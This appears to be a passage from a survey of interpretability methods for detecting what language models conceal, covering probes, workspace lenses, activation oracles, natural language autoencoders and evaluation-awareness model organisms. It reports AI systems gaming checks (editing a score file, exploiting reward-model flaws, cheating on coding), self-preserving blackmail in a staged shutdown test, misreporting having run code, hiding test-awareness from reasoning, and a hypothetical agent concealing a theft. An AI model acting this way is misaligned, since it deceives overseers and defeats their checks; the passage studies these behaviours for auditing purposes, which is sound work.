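Methods that read activations did poorly overall, with one exception. A probe trained on simple honest and dishonest replies got an AUROC of 0.70 on role-playing lies in Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with 0.96 for a Llama model in an earlier study with a similar setup. Reading only the last token raised the Haiku score to 0.82, but the probes did poorly on the model with the hidden objective, and the researchers did not pursue them further. The exception was a lie detector built on an autoencoder direction in Claude Haiku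 3.5 that represents "correct multiple-choice answer". It made no mistakes under harm pressure, so the model still represented which answer was correct while giving an incorrect one, as the sixth premise requires. But the detector was specific to multiple-choice questions, and an auditor would have to find a different direction to catch other kinds of lies.

### Representations shared by speech and reasoning

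Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for representations that a model can put into words and then tested whether it also reasons with them. Their method corrects a flaw in the logit lens, which assumes that middle layers represent words in the same way as the last layer. They measured how a small change at a middle layer changes the final layer, at the same token or any later one, and averaged this over 1,000 texts:

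J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here ∂h_final / ∂h is a table of how much each number in the final activation changes when each number in h changes slightly. If J leaves h unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens. The result is a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say at some point, even if it never says them. About 25 of these words are typically active at once, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. The researchers compare this set to the "global workspace" in some theories of the brain, a small store of information that many processes can use.

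Most of their tests swap one word's direction for another's while the model runs. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, replacing the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" made it say rugby. When they asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. Across 50 two-step questions like this one, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

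The researchers also tested whether other representations of the same concepts affected answers as much. They split the average activation for each unspoken concept into a part made of workspace directions and a remainder. Swapping the workspace part changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions, and swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. When they held the workspace part fixed while swapping the remainder, the second figure fell to 6%. The remainder therefore affected answers mostly through the workspace, even though it contained most of the variation. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has independently replicated some of the findings on an open model.

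This supports the argument from reliance. If a model speaks and reasons from the same record, it can't falsify the record to back up a lie without also damaging its reasoning. To avoid that, it would have to leave the record accurate and change the answer after retrieving it, and investigators might be able to read the answer before the change.

#### Acting on one answer and reporting another

The shared workspace doesn't control everything the model does. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in various languages. For a Spanish passage, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. When asked which language the passage was in, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The false answer in the workspace didn't impair its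 performance on such a heavily practised task.

An investigator who questioned the model during that continuation would have been told "French" while it wrote Spanish. The researchers caused this mismatch, so it doesn't show that training would produce one. Still, it is a clear case of a model acting competently on one answer while reporting a different, false one. The researchers also say that a sufficiently practised form of misbehaviour might bypass the workspace.

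A related experiment is more encouraging for hijacking. A model continuing a passage with lines of a fixed width broke them in about the right places, but no number for the width appeared in the workspace. The number did appear when the researchers asked how wide the lines were. Asking was enough to bring information from a specialised process to a place where the model could report it.

#### Whether the workspace shows what a model conceals

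Several of the examples come from safety tests. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance score, it edited the file of scores instead, and "manipulation" appeared in its workspace as it typed the false values. Another example concerns whether the situation is a test, which investigators asked the payroll agent earlier. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive who was about to shut it down was having an affair. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the workspace early on, and the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed those words and similar ones from the workspace, it attempted blackmail in 13.

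So the model's good behaviour depended partly on its internal answer that the scenario wasn't real. It often stated this openly, writing in its reasoning that the scenario was a test in 71% of the unaltered runs. In most of the altered runs, it still declined to blackmail anyone, usually because it considered blackmail wrong.

Models with planted secrets provide a better test of concealment. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model trained to please flawed scoring systems, as in Wang and colleagues' hidden-objective setting. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its workspace even when the user asked what 17 times 23 was, but never appeared in a model without the hidden objective. The logit lens did not detect either word.

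A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks had "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" in its workspace when asked for an ordinary credit-card number checker. But the same words had appeared before it practised cheating, when it had only read documents about it. They may reflect what the model had read more than what it intended to do with this program. An auditor could reasonably inspect the code more closely because of them, but they don't establish whether it is sabotaged. The method is also limited to concepts that a single token can express.

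#### Training the words changes the reasoning

The final experiment bears on whether rewarding certain replies changes only the replies. The researchers took 10,000 unfinished tasks, interrupted each with a request, such as one to pause and consider any relevant principles, and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to respond with a thoughtful reflection. They didn't train it on how to continue the task. Afterwards, it behaved less dishonestly on Anthropic's tests, even when nobody interrupted it. The words "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in its workspace during these tasks, and removing the words that training had added undid most of the improvement.

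Training the model's answers to questions had also changed the information it acted on without being asked. The change was for the better in this case, but similar training could presumably instill a falsehood. A company that trained a model to say "I have no hidden goals" might alter the record from which the model reasons about its goals. The internal answer would then match the spoken one, and hijacking would seem to confirm the denial even if it were false. When a fact matters to the model's tasks, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, a false internal answer would cause mistakes that training would tend to correct. That protection is weaker for a false denial that doesn't affect the model's performance.

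### Deception with no deceptive part

An agent can also mislead people without any part of it comparing the truth with what they want to hear. In the worrying version of this, which alignment researchers call deep deceptiveness, general problem-solving leads to deceptive behaviour through steps that each look harmless, so there is no deceptive component to find.

Suppose developers have trained the vault agent until they can find no sign that it intends to mislead. The agent learns that its work goes better when the owner doesn't interrupt, and that she interrupts most often after long reports. It tries shorter formats and settles on the one that brings the fewest interruptions, which happens to leave out the motor logs that would show a theft. It has never represented anything like "the owner mustn't find out". If investigators inserted the question "Are you deceiving the owner?", the answer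 would be no, which would be correct about the agent's intentions.

This is a bigger problem for detectors that look for deception than for investigators who ask where the diamond is. The agent has no reason to keep a false record of the diamond's location, so they could learn the truth regardless of how the agent came to write its reports. They could also ask about consequences, such as "Would the owner step in if she saw the motor logs?" An agent that is good at avoiding interruptions should be able to answer that.

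But the investigators have to think of the right question, and the same kind of problem-solving could affect what the agent knows. If weighing the pedestal tends to create extra work, the agent may stop weighing it, much as people leave bills unopened. It would then have no accurate answer for the investigators to find.

### Training against the reader

If developers train a model until some method of reading it no longer reports dishonesty, they may have made the model honest or taught it to represent the same things in a way the method misses. The argument from reliance partly addresses this problem. A model that acts on a hidden fact still has to hold it somewhere, and if it reasons from the same representations that the method reads, moving the fact elsewhere could make its reasoning worse. The Spanish passages suggest that this protection wouldn't cover well-practised behaviour. Wang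 and colleagues note that their detectors would have to withstand such training before anyone could use them in it, but they didn't test this.

The simpler response is to use the method only for audits and never train on its output. This still only slows the problem down, because developers who discard every version of a model that fails an audit, and keep trying until one passes, are also selecting for models whose beliefs the audit can't detect.

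## Models trained to answer questions about activations

Inserting a question into a running model may change what the model does, and the model may have no process that can answer it. The main alternative is to copy some of the model's activations, without interfering with its run, and give them to a second model along with a question in ordinary English. This second model, called the reader, has been trained on many examples to answer questions about activations. The original model is called the target.

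With hijacking, the answer is f(q*, m), because the target's own process f applies the investigators' question q* to the material m. With a reader R, it is

answer = R(q*, h)

where h stands for the copied activations. The target never receives the question, so it can't notice it, refuse it or mistake it for a thought of its own. Investigators don't have to find where the target holds its questions or express theirs in its format, since training teaches the reader to connect English with activations. The drawback is that the answer now comes from the reader. It could be something the target had worked out, something the reader worked out from the same evidence, or a guess.

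A trained reader closely resembles the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined for the vault, and its success in training is similarly ambiguous. It could be translating what the target represents, or it could be reconstructing the text the target has read and answering as anyone who had read that text would. In the second case, investigators could get the same answers by showing the text to another model.

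### Readers without training

Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, used a copy of the target model, with no further training, as the reader. To find out what an activation for "Italy" contains, Patchscopes puts it into a prompt such as "The official currency of", where the country's name would go, and lets the copy continue the text. This reverses Variengien and Winsor's request-patching, which moved the activation for a question into a prompt with different material.

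The method is brittle. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, attribute this to a mismatch between the activations a model normally has at its input and those in its middle layers. The copy was never trained on middle-layer activations in place of input words. They therefore trained a model to answer questions about such activations and compared it with Patchscopes on six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. With activations from the first 15 layers of Llama 3 8B, Patchscopes averaged 32% accuracy, linear probes 38% and the trained model 70%. The probes outperformed the trained model on one of the six, the position an athlete plays.

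These scores measure how well a reader can identify the subject and then answer. They don't show that the target had recalled the fact, because a reader that recognises Italy in the activation can supply "euro" from its own memory.

### Training a reader on hidden instructions

To train a model to answer questions about activations, researchers need activations paired with questions and correct answers, but they can't look those answers up. Pan and colleagues got around this by deciding in advance what the target model would do. They put an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, before an ordinary request, such as a question about the colour of the sky. A language model then wrote questions and answers about the instruction's effect. For example, the answer to "How will the assistant speak?" would be "Like a pirate". The final dataset had 16,732 items, covering goals, personas and information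 supplied in the prompt.

The reader starts as a copy of the target. For each item, the researchers take the target's activations from layer 15, put them into the reader at its first layer, and adjust the reader to increase

log P(answer | activations, question)

Early versions often failed on new material, partly because a reader given activations from the instruction itself could simply recover the word "pirate" from them. The researchers therefore often supplied only activations from the request that followed. These still carry traces of the instruction, because the target attended to it while processing the request.

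In one test, the reader had to identify the famous person that a hidden instruction had told the target to play. The reader received only activations from the user's messages. GPT-4 received the text of the whole conversation, including the target's replies, but not the hidden instruction. When all 25 candidates were scientists, the reader beat GPT-4 by 19 percentage points. In one conversation, the target hinted that it was a codebreaker, which fit both Alan Turing and Claude Shannon. Nothing in the text distinguished the two, but the reader gave details specific to Shannon, the right answer. When the same version of Llama was both target and reader, accuracy on the scientists rose with model size, from 12% for the 1-billion-parameter version to 92% for the 8-billion version.

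So the activations contained information that the visible conversation didn't, but it came from an instruction in the target's prompt, which an auditor would normally have in full. The experiment shows that a reader can recover hidden text. It would be more useful to recover information that the target has but that never appeared in its prompt or conversation.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their reader may make things up, but they take some reassurance from using it in reverse. They changed the target's weights so that the reader would give a chosen answer about it, such as that it was a rogue chemist, hacker or biologist. The target refused all 30 harmful requests in their test before the change and complied with all of them afterwards. Whatever the reader responds to in the activations therefore also affects the target's behaviour, at least for broad traits like these. The survey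 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists the generality of what such a reader learns among the method's technical challenges.

### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained readers on a much wider range of tasks, hoping that these readers, called activation oracles, would answer almost any question.

1. The target processes some text. Investigators choose a layer, usually halfway through the model, and copy the activations at one or more tokens.

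2. They write a prompt for the oracle that gives the layer number, a row of question marks, one for each activation, and then their question. With three activations, this might be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?"

3. As the oracle processes the prompt, they add each copied activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching question mark, just after its second layer:

   new h = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

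Here ‖h‖ is the length of the vector h. The formula keeps v's direction but scales v to the same length as h, so activations from any layer arrive at a similar strength.

4. The oracle writes its answer in words.

The researchers added the activations to h because replacing it, as Pan and colleagues had done, made the oracle's activations at those positions grow up to 100,000-fold during training. Like the LatentQA reader, the oracle starts as a copy of the target. Its training set had about a million examples.

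| Training task | Examples | What the oracle has to give |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting context | 600,000 | The words just before or after the tokens that the activations came from |
| Classifying text | 336,000 | Yes or no, for example to whether a statement is true |
| Hidden instructions | 64,000 | Answers to the questions from LatentQA |

Predicting context needs no labels, so researchers can make as many training examples as they like from ordinary text. The task also directly trains the oracle to reconstruct the target model's input. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took about 10 hours on a single chip.

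#### Four auditing tasks

Three of the tests used the secret-keeping models built by Cywiński and colleagues, which hide a word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender. The oracles had been trained only on the original models, before those models were trained to keep secrets. Each secretive model was asked directly for its secret and gave a harmless reply. The oracle then answered one question about the activations. The table gives scores out of 100, alongside the earlier results from Cywiński and colleagues.

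| Secret | Oracle | Best earlier method using activations | Best conversational method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 21 | 4 | 7 |
| Encoded instruction | 59 | 52 | 97 |
| User's gender | 97 | 87 | 98 |

The secret word is the most informative case because the request gave no hints about the word and the oracle had never learned it. When the oracle named the word, the information must have come from the activations. The oracle succeeded only 21% of the time, but this still shows that the activations contain some trace of the word more often than earlier methods could detect.

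The encoded instruction is weaker evidence because it appears in the target's prompt. An oracle that reconstructed the encoded text could perhaps decode it itself. In the gender test, the oracle had only two options.

Some choices also depended on known answers. For each secret, the researchers wrote two questions for the oracle and chose the better one on a separate set of prompts. Reading one token instead of all of them clearly improved results on the secret word but worsened them on most other tests. An auditor who didn't know the answers couldn't make these choices in the same way.

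The fourth test used six models that the researchers had trained on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, mixed with ordinary chat. They asked each original model and its retrained version for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, then subtracted one set of activations from the other. The oracle described the difference, and a separate AI auditor used ten such descriptions to work out what the training had been about. The oracle scored 2 out of 5, the same as an earlier method that needed tuning for each task. A score of 2 means finding the topic, such as finance, without noticing that the advice was bad. Outside their topic, five of the six models behaved well, so a higher score may not have been possible. The test mostly shows that an oracle can identify the subject of the training, which is easier than detecting bad intentions.

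More varied training helped. The oracle trained on all three tasks did best in ten of twelve combinations of model and test, and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two. Even with the number of examples held at 400,000, replacing some of the labelled questions with context prediction improved most scores. Learning to reconstruct text appears to make an oracle better at answering questions about things the text doesn't contain.

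#### Whose conclusion the answer reports

A summary of the work, published on Anthropic's alignment research site, gives an example of how an oracle can mislead without making anything up. Suppose a target represents several facts about a user that together suggest the user is Irish, but has never inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict where users come from might make that inference itself, and its correct answer about the user would then give a false picture of what the target believes.

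This error could matter a lot for the payroll agent. Its activations surely contain the fact that every employee is named John Smith. An oracle asked whether the agent thinks the job is a test could infer a test from the names and answer yes, even if the agent had attributed the names to a faulty export. A simple probe is less prone to this error because it can compute so little on its own. If a probe can separate tests from live jobs, the target has probably done most of the inference itself. An oracle is a whole language model, with dozens of layers it can use to draw its own conclusions from the activations.

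Oracles also guess. Karvonen and colleagues report frequent mistakes, and they did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, so the oracles often answer with little evidence. Investigators can set a threshold on a probe's score or on the target's own probabilities for two words, but a confident sentence from an oracle is harder to interpret.

### Testing whether a reader adds anything to the text

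Information about a model is privileged if investigators can get it from the model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) introduced a test for this. Karvonen and colleagues describe the test and run their own version. Researchers further train a target on facts about invented people, then give it a prompt containing only a person's name and ask a reader about that person. The reader has never seen the facts and the prompt doesn't state them, so the reader can't answer by reconstructing the prompt. In the original study, LatentQA readers did only slightly better than chance, and the difference was not statistically significant.

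Karvonen and colleagues invented 100 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They shuffled these details so that they couldn't be guessed from the names. For example, Ahmed Hassan might come from Italy and like jollof rice. They trained target models on 500 short texts about each person. They then gave the models the prompt "My name is" followed by a name, and asked the oracle questions such as what the person's favourite food was.

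For the three open models, untrained readers answered about 5% of these questions correctly, and fully trained oracles answered about 14%. The open models themselves answered over 80% correctly when asked directly. For Claude Haiku 3.5, fully trained oracles answered 35% correctly, though more varied training made no clear difference there. So the oracles obtain some privileged information, but they miss most of the information the target models have.

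Part of the shortfall may come from the targets. They did little better than chance when the same facts were asked as yes-or-no questions, so they may be able to recall the facts only when asked in a particular way. A target may also not retrieve someone's favourite food when it processes only their name, which would leave the oracle no answer to find in the activations. Llama's transplanted queries similarly failed when the model hadn't retrieved people's nationalities. Hijacking could in principle do better here, because the question would prompt the target to retrieve the answer. Surprisingly, the oracles for Llama and Qwen beat their own targets on the yes-or-no questions, so an oracle may be able to use information that its target can't use in that format.

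Investigators could run a similar check on an ordinary target by asking a language model the same questions about the text alone. If that model does as well as the reader, the activations have added nothing, however accurate the reader is. Karvonen and colleagues ran a small test of this kind, asking an oracle which statements in a film description the target was unsure of. The oracle flagged three statements, two of which were among the description's three errors. Asking the target follow-up questions worked about as well.

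A stronger check would keep the text fixed and change the activations. Suppose investigators alter the vault agent's record of the diamond, and the agent calls off the guards in response. A reader that uses this record should also change its answer, while one that reconstructs the motor logs and reasons from them should not. The next method passed a simple test of this kind.

### Limiting what the reader receives

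*Predictive Concept Decoders*, from the research group Transluce, puts a narrow channel between the target and the reader. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) train an encoder that compares each activation with a dictionary of 32,768 directions, which they call concepts, keeps the 16 that match most strongly and discards the rest:

compressed activation = E × top16(D × activation + b)

D holds the dictionary, b is a constant, top16 sets all but the 16 largest numbers to zero, and E converts the result into a form the reader can take as input. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer. Because the reader gets these concepts instead of the original activation, all its information about the target comes from concepts that an investigator can look up.

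Training has two stages. In the first, the encoder and reader train together on web text split into 16-token pieces. The target processes two consecutive pieces, the encoder compresses its activations on the second, and the reader learns to predict the third. In the second stage, the researchers freeze the encoder and train the reader on questions about what Llama 3.1 8B assumes about its users, such as whether they are married.

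In the test that comes closest to changing the activations alone, the researchers gave the target only the message "Hi." and steered it towards a concept such as oceans or denim. When asked what the target was thinking about, the reader named the right concept much more often than a LatentQA reader or the target itself did. The reader can't have got its answer from the text, since "Hi." doesn't mention the concept. But a strong injected direction is a much clearer signal than most of what a model represents without steering.

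Other results are harder to interpret. The researchers asked Llama for large prime numbers it didn't know, such as the 9,973rd, and gave it the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When they later asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama usually claimed to have found a clever method. The readers reported the shortcut far more often. But the shortcut was in the user's message, so someone who had read the message would have said the same. One LatentQA answer even recited the number.

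#### Checking an answer against the concepts

The channel's main benefit is that it lets investigators check surprising answers. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually said it was concerned for the user's safety. When asked whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, the reader mentioned legal liability about half the time. For 48 of the 50 requests, one of the strongest concepts had a description that included legal contexts and responsibility. Huang and colleagues treat this as independent support because a separate automated process wrote the description from examples of text. However, the description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept may have been active for a reason unrelated to law. Comparing refusals with harmless replies would help rule that out.

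Another case provides better support. The target, Llama, often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When the reader was asked what the target was considering apart from numbers, its answers mentioned dates and times about 30% of the time. Concepts related to dates were among the strongest over 90% of the time. Earlier research had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error, so the reader had identified a cause of the target's mistake, as the standard of use requires.

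The narrow channel can also discard information that investigators need. In one test, the researchers disguised harmful requests in ways that fooled Llama and asked the reader what the target was thinking about. When a request was presented as a dream, the reader recognised the harmful content half the time, while every other method did so less than 30% of the time. With a different disguise, the reader recognised the harmful content more than three times as often when the researchers removed the channel. However, removing the channel also removes the list of concepts that an investigator could check the answer against.

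### Descriptions without a question

Asking a reader "Does the model think this is a test?" tells it which answer might be interesting. A natural language autoencoder avoids this by describing an activation without receiving a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target. One turns an activation h into a few paragraphs of English, and the other turns the paragraphs back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards both for making ĥ close to h:

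loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

recovered share = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − mean activation‖²

A recovered share of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and a share of 1 is perfect. The researchers first train both copies on summaries of text, which gives a share of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Nobody has to label what an activation means, so the describer has no human judgements to imitate. The two copies could instead develop a private code that only looks like English. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The recovered share fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

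The descriptions often contain false details. One description of a text about Korean historical records included a source that the text never mentioned. The researchers found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. They look for repeated themes in the descriptions and confirm them by other means. These findings concern claims about the text, which anyone can check. Claims about what the target believes may be more or less reliable.

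Researchers can test such claims by editing a description. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbits to mice, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The couplet then ended differently about half the time, most often with "mouse" or "house".

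In another case, the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, but the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering the model to match made it give odd numbers much more often. The edit contained no instruction to prefer odd numbers, so it seems to have changed something the model used in choosing. Steering in random directions had less effect.

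#### Finding a hidden objective

The researchers also gave the tool to an AI auditor investigating the model that Wang and colleagues had used. That model exploits flaws in the systems that score its replies, and to succeed, the auditor had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting known flaws. With the tool's descriptions, the auditor sometimes succeeded without access to any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Sparse autoencoder features didn't reliably help.

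With this result, it is especially hard to tell whether the answers report the target's knowledge or the describer's. The describer began as a copy of the secretive target model, which had learned about the flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study. The describer's own weights therefore contained the story, and some of its descriptions named the study. Those descriptions might have reported what the target was representing, or the describer might have recognised the subject and added the study from its own weights. Either would help an auditor find the hidden objective, but only the first would show that the target was representing the study when it put chocolate in a recipe.

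The choice of layer also mattered. Describers trained on activations from two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual flaws, such as the preference for chocolate, but never the general idea of exploiting scoring systems, which those trained just before the midpoint did mention. An auditor who had chosen the later layer would have found no sign of this objective and might have concluded that the model didn't have it.

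Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained their describers further to answer questions, using LatentQA's data. Rewording a question changed accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. The resulting oracles also produced confident but invented explanations. One gave a reason involving memorable brand names when asked about a query on bypassing electronic locks. The researchers found these inventions harder to detect than those in unprompted descriptions, because the question had supplied a subject for a plausible story.

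### Whether the model thinks it is being tested

Developers need to know when a model recognises a test, since a model that does may behave better. They usually count how often its written reasoning mentions being tested, but a falling count could mean that the model recognises fewer tests or that it mentions them less often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites findings by the UK's AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When the institute asked after a conversation whether it had been a test, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

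Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognized tests without saying so by describing the activations at 50 random tokens of each reply. They counted a conversation as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. By this measure, the model showed awareness in two ordinary coding sessions (4%), both about designing tests. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. The rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards believing it was in a test and fell when they steered it away. Making test questions more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

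The researchers conclude that the method can detect unspoken awareness, but they don't claim that it gives accurate probabilities. In a staged blackmail scenario, the method detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in words. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to an explicit statement that the scenario was a test didn't mention testing. All three comparisons concern groups of conversations. They don't establish whether the model recognised a particular test, because nobody knew what it believed in any one case.

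#### A model that marks the tests it recognises

Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism to supply that missing answer. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add a section sign, §, to their replies whenever they believe they are being evaluated. A system prompt told the model that it belonged to this family. At first it reasoned openly about whether it was in a test and whether to add the sign. The researchers had another model edit those passages out of the reasoning, then trained the Qwen model to prefer the edited versions. In its reasoning, the finished model rarely discusses being tested, but it still adds the sign to its reply.

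Telling the model whether it is being evaluated changes how often the sign appears. On a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5% of replies normally, 94% when the system prompt stated that this was an evaluation, and none when it stated that it wasn't. Without such a statement, the sign mostly tracked whether a prompt looked like an exam question, and it appeared in nearly all replies to one multiple-choice benchmark. It did not track the suspicion that someone was testing the model's intentions, which the original model had often expressed on safety tests. It was also rare when the model had to act as an agent, even if the prompt stated that the task was an evaluation. The sign therefore labels one kind of recognition well but is unreliable for cases like the payroll agent.

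The researchers trained an activation oracle on the original Qwen model, so it had no way to know what the sign meant. They gave it an activation from the model organism, taken before the sign appeared, and asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. Each answer received a score:

s = (score the oracle gives "evaluation") − (score it gives "deployment")

Language models often favour whichever option comes first or last, so the researchers asked the question in both orders and also averaged the two scores, (s₁ + s₂) / 2. If the order shifted every score by the same amount, the AUROC wouldn't change, but averaging helps when the shift varies between prompts.

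They tested 18 versions of this, combining three depths, the two orders and their average, and whether or not they wrote the start of the oracle's answer. They compared the oracle with ten linear probes and with the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues had used to read a model's workspace. All three methods worked best on the activation just before the model starts reasoning. The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each, where 0.5 is chance.

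| Prompts | Best probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users' conversations (WildChat) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

EvalAwareBench and Triggers are collections for studying whether models recognise tests. None of the methods clearly beat chance on Triggers. The good results on the reasoning problems are weak evidence, because a method could score well by recognising the wording. The first word of those prompts, "Answer" or "Make", predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.97.

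The oracle's median of 0.63 is probably too high, because the researchers chose the best of the 18 versions using the same four sets of prompts. That version always named deployment first, so averaging over both orders did no better. The same model without oracle training reached 0.58 when they chose its best version in the same way, so training on a million examples of reading activations might have added only about 0.05.

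The failure might not lie entirely with the oracle. The model may not yet have recognised the test when the researchers took the activation. But activations from later in its reasoning gave worse results, and they should not have if the model recognised the test later. The model could also have learned to add the sign to anything that looks like an exam question, without forming a belief that the oracle would describe as being in evaluation. The strong effect of the system prompt counts against this, though not decisively. Donnelly and colleagues consider their test easy because the model relies on obvious cues and adding the sign is itself a kind of public admission.

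Apart from the differences in model and method, these results are compatible with the ones for Opus 4.6, because a measure can rise and fall with awareness across hundreds of conversations while barely distinguishing one prompt from another. Such a measure is good enough to compare two versions of a test, but it would help the payroll investigators less, because they have only one run of one agent.

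## Giving a model a separate role that answers questions about it

Investigators could train the target model itself to answer questions about itself, rather than training a second model to read its activations. This training adds a new question-answering process to the network and rewards it for accuracy, whereas hijacking uses a process the model already has. The model's own layers still process both the question and the material, but investigators no longer have to find where the model represents questions. This is better than training a second model only if the target can learn to report on itself better than an outside model can.

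### Training models to explain their own computations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested this by training models to predict the results of interpretability experiments. The experiments supply the correct answers, so nobody has to decide what the target believes. If T(M, q) is the experimental result that answers question q about target M, training adjusts the explaining model to increase

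log P(T(M, q) | q)

They used three kinds of question:

- What does a given direction in the target's activations respond to? For a direction that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the answer would be "city names".
- How would the target's output change if researchers patched in an activation from another prompt, such as one about Rome instead of Paris?
- How would the target's answer to a multiple-choice question change if the prompt didn't include a hint?

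The table gives scores out of 100. The target was Llama 3.1 8B for the first task and Qwen3-8B for the other two. In each task, whichever of the two was not the target served as the outside model.

| Task | Target, trained | Outside model, trained | Target, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a direction | 76 | 70 | 40 |
| Predicting the effect of a patch | 64 | 54 | 5 |
| Predicting the effect of removing a hint | 83 | 58 | 9 |

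The target also needed fewer examples to learn. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama reached 71% of its final score for describing directions, while Qwen reached 35% of its own final score, which was lower than Llama's.

However, two other versions of Llama described the directions just as well. Llama 3 8B, an earlier release, and the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions both scored 77. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 64, or 74 when the researchers first fitted a conversion between its activations and the target's. In general, a model did better the more its activations resembled the target's. The advantage on this task therefore seems to come from familiarity with the format of the activations, which closely related models share.

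The hint task probably works differently, because the explaining model receives only text. A copy of the target can predict what the target would say without the hint by considering the question, and it will tend to make the same mistakes. An outside model has to learn what those mistakes are. Being able to answer as the target would helps the copy predict the target's behaviour, but it doesn't require access to what happened inside the target during the original run.

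### Adding an observer to the conversation

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) applies the idea to detecting misbehaviour. A conversation with a language model normally has system, user and assistant roles. The researchers added two more to Qwen3.6-27B. One asks questions about the assistant, and the other, called the observer, answers them in the third person. Questions placed just after the user's message are about what the assistant will do, and those placed after the reply are about what it did. The assistant never receives these questions or answers, so they can't affect its later replies, whereas a question inserted into the ordinary conversation might.

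Because the observer is a separate role, developers can reward it only for accuracy, while they also train the assistant for other things, such as pleasing users. In one example, the assistant claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it. The observer answered that the assistant had not run the code.

Because both roles share weights, the observer can use the computation that produced the assistant's reply. In the main tests it could do this only approximately, because the original model had written the replies before the observer training. The observer had to reconstruct the activations by rereading the text with slightly different weights.

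#### Learning from examples

The first stage used about 50,000 examples, half of each kind. For questions about what the assistant would do, the researchers sampled five replies to each prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote questions whose answers fit at least four of the five replies. In one example, the prompt was an arithmetic problem about rowing speeds, and the observer had to predict the phrase the assistant would begin with.

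For questions about what the assistant had done, the researchers used a system prompt to give the assistant an unusual trait, such as the tone of a disappointed museum educator. Haiku wrote questions about the reply, such as whether it followed the user's formatting request. The researchers then removed the system prompt, so the observer had to answer from the rest of the conversation, and the activations contained no trace of the prompt. Pan and colleagues' reader, by contrast, received activations that the target had computed with the hidden instruction in place. These examples, which make up half of the observer's total, therefore mainly teach it to judge visible text. About 15% of their answers mistakenly include a quotation from a different reply in the same batch.

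#### Learning from checkable predictions

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the observer reasoned before answering and received a reward that depended on its final answer. Some questions were multiple-choice, with one option describing Qwen's reply to a prompt and the others describing replies from four other models, so the observer had to predict how Qwen in particular would respond. The researchers kept a question only if the correct option also fit at least three of four new replies from Qwen.

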